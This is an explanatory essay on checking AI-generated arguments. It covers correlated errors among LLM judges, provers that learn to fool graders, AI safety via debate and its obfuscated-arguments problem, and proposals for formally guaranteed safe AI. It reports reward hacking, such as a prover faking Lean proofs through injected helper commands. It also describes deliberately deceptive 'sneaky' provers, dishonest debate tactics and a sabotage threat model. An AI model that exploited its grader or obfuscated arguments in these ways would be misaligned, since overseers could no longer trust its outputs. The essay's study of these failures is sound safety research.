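Real graders often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always err together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average among nine models was 0.39. Neither figure comes from grading proofs, but they can show how much shared errors would matter. If two graders are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong about the same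 proof with probability 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Graders that must accept | Correct proofs passed (of 100) | Wrong proofs passed (of 900) | Share of passed proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Two, independent errors | 81 | 9 | 10% |
| Two, correlation 0.21 | 83 | 26 | 24% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 85 | 41 | 32% |
| Two that always agree | 90 | 90 | 50% |

Almost three times as many wrong proofs pass when judges are even modestly correlated as when they are independent. By a standard formula, k judges with correlation ρ provide as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the other study's nine to about 2.2. In that study, all nine judges were wrong on the same 5.1% of items, so no vote among them could have corrected those errors.

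Models trained on similar text by similar methods may accept the same false statement, just as referees in one field may. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge model marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers itself. The judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence between the errors of the most accurate models, even across providers.

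Training may not fully explain the errors that automatic judges make. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two kinds of automatic judge and found that they erred in the same places. It lists possible causes, including overly literal reading, unstated conventions and disagreement among the human raters, but its data cannot show which of them are responsible.

Averaging several marks for the same proof helps when a grader is erratic. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* compares marks from the model Nemotron with human marks on 90 proofs. A single Nemotron mark had a correlation of 0.56 with the human mark, and the average of five had a correlation of 0.73. Adding a model from another company raised this above 0.8. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't reveal an error that every run misses.

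### Training a prover against a grader

Developers also use graders to train models that write proofs, through a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several proofs of each theorem, the grader scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write proofs like the high-scoring ones.

The prover may learn to produce wrong proofs that the grader accepts. In the earlier example, the grader accepted 90 wrong proofs, and training would reward those as much as the 90 correct ones. If the wrong proofs share a feature, such as a confident phrase in place of a difficult step, the prover will use it more often. The grader's 10% error rate would no longer apply, because it was measured on proofs that nobody had optimised to get past the grader.

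*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) isolates this mechanism in a task where a model must make a series of replacements. Its imperfect checker checks only the last pair in the final answer, so an answer with that pair right and the others wrong earns the full reward.

A clear example of such exploitation comes from formal proof. While training *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), its developers saw the share of proofs that passed jump suddenly at around the 80th training step. Their checking program allowed the prover to add its own commands and helper definitions to the Lean code, and the prover had learned to use these to produce fake proofs. The developers closed the loopholes and restarted from step 80, which largely stopped the cheating. A language model that grades prose proofs has no comparable list of loopholes to close, because it passes any argument it judges convincing.

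Even without any training, a prover can come to exploit a grader's weaknesses. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes how a model that keeps revising a proof in response to a grader's comments can end up with one that is still wrong but that the grader accepts. To check for this, human experts marked one full run for each of two Gemini models without seeing the automatic marks. Their marks were highly consistent with the automatic ones, so the method tested seems to have avoided the problem.

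DeepSeekMath-V2 provides direct and fairly encouraging evidence about training against a prose grader. Shao and colleagues had the prover write a proof and then assess it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%. A prover that wrote a hopeless proof and accurately said so could earn 0.24, while one that claimed the same proof was perfect would earn nothing if the grader noticed the flaw. If the grader missed it, the false claim could earn the full reward of 1.

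Mathematicians then marked the system's highest-scoring proofs and judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The prover had therefore learned to write proofs that satisfied experts as well as the automatic checks. But these were contest problems, and Shao and colleagues do not report how often a proof that passed all the automatic checks was wrong.

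Shao and colleagues also retrained the grader as the prover improved. In the last two rounds they used automatic labels instead of human ones. The grader examined each proof many times, and further checks tested whether the errors it reported were real. Proofs with no confirmed error went into the training data as correct. This works well for errors that the grader finds occasionally, but a proof with an error it never finds is labelled correct. They say that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures.

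Another reason for caution is that training calls the grader so often that speed matters. *QED-Nano* (2026), which presents a small model for writing proofs, compared possible graders and chose the relatively small GPT-OSS-20B, partly for its speed. The larger GPT-OSS-120B accepted 61% of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' test. QED-Nano's grader had marking schemes, which make grading easier, but a prover in training also has many more chances to find a grader's weak points.

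Getting labels from a kernel can reduce the dependence on fallible ones. *LeanPRM* (2026) provides 10,634 informal proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect, and uses Lean rather than people to label about 152,000 steps. Four of its ten error classes describe failures of the formalisation, so some of the labels reflect difficulties with Lean more than with mathematics. The method also needs a formal version of each proof, and 98% of the examples come from two existing collections of problems written in Lean.

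## AI arguments that have no formal version

Lean can check a step only if someone can state it in Lean, and most of what AI systems write cannot be stated that way. A travel plan, a diagnosis or a case for releasing a new model depends on facts about the world and on words such as "likely" and "harmful", which have no precise definition for a program to apply.

Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlines one such argument. It concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The conclusion that it will not cause serious harm rests on four claims:

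- the system has become good at debate, a training method explained below
- a system that is good at debate is mostly honest
- the system will not become much less honest once the company starts using it
- the place where it works can tolerate some errors

As with a proof, if the four claims together imply the conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least one claim must be false. Readers can also examine the claims separately, and they have to watch for circular reasoning and words that change their meaning.

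The steps in an informal argument are rarely certain. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 37%. Doubt doesn't build up this way in a formal proof, because a sound kernel accepts only valid steps. New information can also overturn a good informal argument. A diagnosis may be the most reasonable conclusion from ten test results and turn out wrong after an eleventh, whereas adding a hypothesis to a valid proof never makes it invalid. There is also no fixed rule for deciding whether an informal step follows, so every check depends on somebody's judgement.

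### Debate

A person who cannot check a whole argument may still be able to check one step if someone points to the right one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through debates in which two systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the version relevant here, one system defends a claim, the other attacks a step in the argument for it, and the judge rules only on that step.

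*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large software change, and a second claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces through the function to defend it. The second disputes a line of the trace that calls a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's servers run a different version of the library. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

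This can greatly reduce how much the judge has to read. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the attacker knows that step 618 is false. The defender has to claim separately that steps 1 to 500 and steps 501 to 1,000 are sound. The attacker disputes the second claim, then the claim about steps 501 to 750, and so on. Ten rounds of halving are enough to reach a single step, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge reads only that step.

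Debate lets a judge assess whether an argument is sound by ruling on a single disputed step. Unlike a kernel, which checks every step, the judge relies on the attacker to find any flawed step.

Irving and his co-authors supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. If both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE, while a judge without a debate is limited to NP. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two agents competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. Recognising a digit involves no chain of reasoning, so this tested only the basic idea.

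Experiments with longer texts have had mixed results. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. In a 2022 study, debate did not help people who had limited time to judge. In a 2023 study, human judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. A 2024 study found that language models trained only to be persuasive could help both people and weaker models to judge. Most of this work used questions about a fictional story, and the debaters could support their answers with verified quotations from it, which judges of a plan or a diagnosis would not have.

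### A flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics problems, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. Debaters who had to defend wrong answers found many ways to avoid losing, and Barnes and Christiano kept changing the rules to stop them.

| Tactic | New rule |
|---|---|
| Avoiding precise answers and steering away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the debate continues with one of them |
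| Making true claims that are misleading when put together | A debater can make the overall inference the next topic |
| Using an ambiguous word and choosing its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater, which does not know how the debate continued |
| Asking the same question again and again | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of its score |
| Claiming more certainty than the evidence supports | The score depends on the probabilities that each side gave |

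The rule about ambiguous words partly serves the same purpose as exact matching in a proof assistant. The rule suits AI systems better than people because developers can copy them.

The last rule is necessary because just declaring a winner rewards overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. The second debater looks better 98% of the time. A score based on the logarithm of the stated probability corrects this. The overconfident debater loses about 0.18 points on average and the accurate one about 0.10, because the score penalizes the overconfident debater much more heavily when the claim is false.

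The dishonest debater can also build a long argument with a few false steps, where neither side knows which steps are false. This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped it.

People can know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. If p is a prime greater than 2, then 2^(p − 1) leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves remainder 64, so 91 is not prime, although the calculation does not give its factors. Suppose a debater claims that 91 is prime because it has no factor from 2 to 45 and none from 46 to 90. One of those two claims must be false, and anyone can soon find the factor 7 and reject the first. Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has factorised. An honest debater can be sure that one of the two corresponding claims about RSA-2048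 is false and have no idea which.

They do not think this example would defeat debate, because the judge might see that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about the factors of a huge number. They could not find such a difference in the physics arguments.

The dishonest debater doesn't need to plan the errors, either. Barnes and Christiano describe a general recipe. The debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and supports their answer, then repeat the process with another subclaim. After many repetitions, a wrong answer will have several false subclaims supporting it, and the debater may not know which ones are false.

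If neither side knows where the false step in the 1,000-step argument is, the attacker cannot guide the judge to it and might as well choose steps at random. The table compares this case with an argument that would fail only if 200 of its steps were false.

| Steps the judge checks | Chance of finding an error if 1 step is false | Chance of finding an error if 200 steps are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 20% |
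| 10 | 1% | 89% |
| 100 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 500 | 50% | over 99.9% |

If one step of a 1,000-step argument is false, an attacker who knows this but doesn't know which step it is can truthfully say only that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the false one. A dishonest attacker can say the same about an argument of that length whose steps are all true. In either case, a judge who checks a few steps will usually find nothing wrong and still not know whom to believe.

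The honest side in these debates often has nothing as decisive as a mathematical counterexample, which settles the matter even if nobody ever finds the bad step. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can have good reason to be 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check. The experts' confidence may come from having seen many similar cases. The honest arguments that people wrote down for the physics problems were long and delicate. An argument already contained about 30 claims when less than half of it had been expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

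A kernel could easily check a thousand steps. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano say that with enough computing power to check every step, the two sides in a debate could write out their arguments in full and have a model trained to imitate a human checker read them. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI system can take more steps than the system could ever write out in a form people could judge.

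### Prover-estimator debate

The 2018 analogy assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps. But these rules require the debaters to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, which loses the main saving in effort.

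The 2025 proposal keeps the saving, but the attacker no longer has to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. She gains points in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction and loses points if she is wrong. A human judges only the last stage.

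Suppose that Alice defends the 1,000-step argument with one false step. She starts by splitting it into ten blocks of 100 steps, and neither she nor Bob can tell which block contains the error. Bob says that exactly one block is faulty and that each has a 90% chance of being sound. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the next round reveals whether the block Alice picks is sound. If she picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the other time:

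0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

On average, Alice gains nothing. Bob has correctly said that the argument as a whole is wrong, without having to find the error. Even if Alice could find it, that would not help her for long, because Bob can use slightly more computing power than she can and adjust his estimates.

A dishonest Bob can use the same method against a sound argument. Suppose all ten blocks are correct and he again says that exactly one is faulty. Alice can gain only 0.1 points by correcting him on any one block, although his estimates have made a true conclusion look false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need an assumption called stability. If every answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be wrong with probability at most ρ · ε, where ρ is a fixed, preferably small, number.

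In the example, a 10% doubt about each of ten blocks was enough to overturn the conclusion completely, so ρ is 10. The paper contrasts this with a claim that most studies support a drug. If 8 out of 12 studies support it, Bob has to overturn at least two to remove the majority. Spread evenly over the eight, that is a 25% doubt about each, so ρ is 4, and Alice has a much larger error to point out. Bob still needs to doubt each favourable study by about 25% if there are 1,200 studies in the same proportions, whereas a doubt of 0.1% per step is enough to overturn a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right.

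The paper's main theorem on prover-estimator debate shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can find a stable way to split the problem into subclaims it can answer. The theorem also shows that for a dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average, whether or not the argument is stable. The protocol may therefore reject correct arguments that depend on many delicate steps, but it does not have to accept incorrect ones. The paper gives mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on individual subclaims, and suggests that future debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

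This is progress on the question of who should win when neither side can find the flaw, but it does not help check a long, fragile argument that is correct. The guarantee also holds only on average, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular question. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but gives no practical way to train him, because its procedure for constructing him requires the true answers.

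The theorem also assumes that the human judge's answers are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human errors among the problems they have not solved. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) focuses on this weakness, as its title indicates.

According to a footnote in the paper's July 2026 revision, the main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability. The last three of the six authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error. The acknowledgements thank Lean for refusing to accept Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

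### Training solutions that people can check

Debate assumes the judge can at least understand the disputed step. To test how training affects the readability of solutions, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. The model got better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible.

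They then asked 75 people to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each. After removing four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements. People could reliably tell correct from incorrect solutions before the training, but afterwards they were noticeably slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. The time limit probably exaggerates the effect, since longer solutions take longer to read.

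To remedy this, they trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the larger model to play either a helpful role, which rewarded correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, or a sneaky role, which rewarded incorrect solutions that the verifier rated as correct. After each round they trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions.

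The deceptions became more subtle. In one late example, two people need enough paint to cover 1,150 square feet, and a gallon covers 400. The solution is clear and orderly, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so its answer is four gallons instead of three. People seemed to find later deceptions harder to spot, but the evidence is a pilot study with ten judges that Kirchner and colleagues themselves call potentially flawed.

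The helpful solutions became easier for people to judge over the rounds of training. By the end, they were about as easy to check as solutions from before training, and many more of them were correct. The model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. Rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, with no bonus for being right, eventually pushed its accuracy below 20% as it exploited the verifier.

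All of this depended on easy problems with known answers, and developers have no known answer for a safety case or a new theorem. Later results from mathematics are mixed. Experts gave nearly full marks to the best proofs from DeepSeekMath-V2, which was also trained against a grader. Mathematicians found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper hard to read, but any proof that long would be.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest avoiding the tax by using two models. One would solve the problem in whatever way works best, and the other would rewrite its solution so that people can read it. The Navier–Stokes episode shows that this also carries a risk, because a rewritten argument can be easier to follow but differ from the argument that produced the answer.

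### Proving that an AI system is safe

A more ambitious approach would make the safety case formal. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of dangerous systems should provide a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally backed by a formal proof. They say tests cannot provide such a guarantee because testers may miss a serious failure. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users bypassed its safety precautions within a day of its release.

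The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification.

The specification for a delivery robot might be that it never hits a person. The world model would describe the robot's motors and sensors, the floor, and how fast people can move. A proof could then cover every situation the model allows, including ones nobody thought to test. It would not cover a wet floor if the model included only dry ones. Fetzer's argument about computer programs applies directly, because a proof cannot show that the physical world matches the model.

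The specification is harder to write for a system that talks to people. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A narrower rule, that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Someone therefore has to choose a definition and decide whether it is good enough, much as someone has to read the formal statement of a theorem.

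Critics say that the world model is an even bigger obstacle. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification deduces results from fully specified rules, and the real world can rarely be described so completely. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, objects to proposals for guarantees about biology. It compares what these proposals require to "a thousand years of progress in microbiology" and notes that scientists do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

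Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They first reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan proven safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The guarantee then accounts for errors in the model, but it may be weak. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of error per step, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only about 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step, and somebody has to justify that figure with evidence from outside the proof.

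They also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This doesn't show that the readable models they need are possible, because an AI system might predict people very well with a model that nobody can read. They acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. Their alternative is to leave people's behaviour open and prove that the system is safe whatever people do, within limits. That could work for the robot, which can slow down whenever someone is near. It is less promising for a chatbot, because almost any advice is harmful if a person uses it badly enough.

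The best reply from defenders of world models is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and with a world model those assumptions are at least written down where people can examine them. A company that relies on testing also assumes that its tests resemble real use, usually without writing this down.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent under its strict definitions. A safe system never makes a false claim, and a generally intelligent one always matches or exceeds human ability. Like the theorem about faithful translation into Lean, this impossibility result concerns a standard of perfection, and it does not rule out a proof that a particular robot avoids collisions.

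Engineers already write formal specifications for robots, drones and the software in medical devices. The FAR.AI talk supports using AI to produce formally verified software, but argues that this is no substitute for work on AI safety, partly because developers who built only such software could not compete with those building generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues think systems with guarantees could remain competitive.
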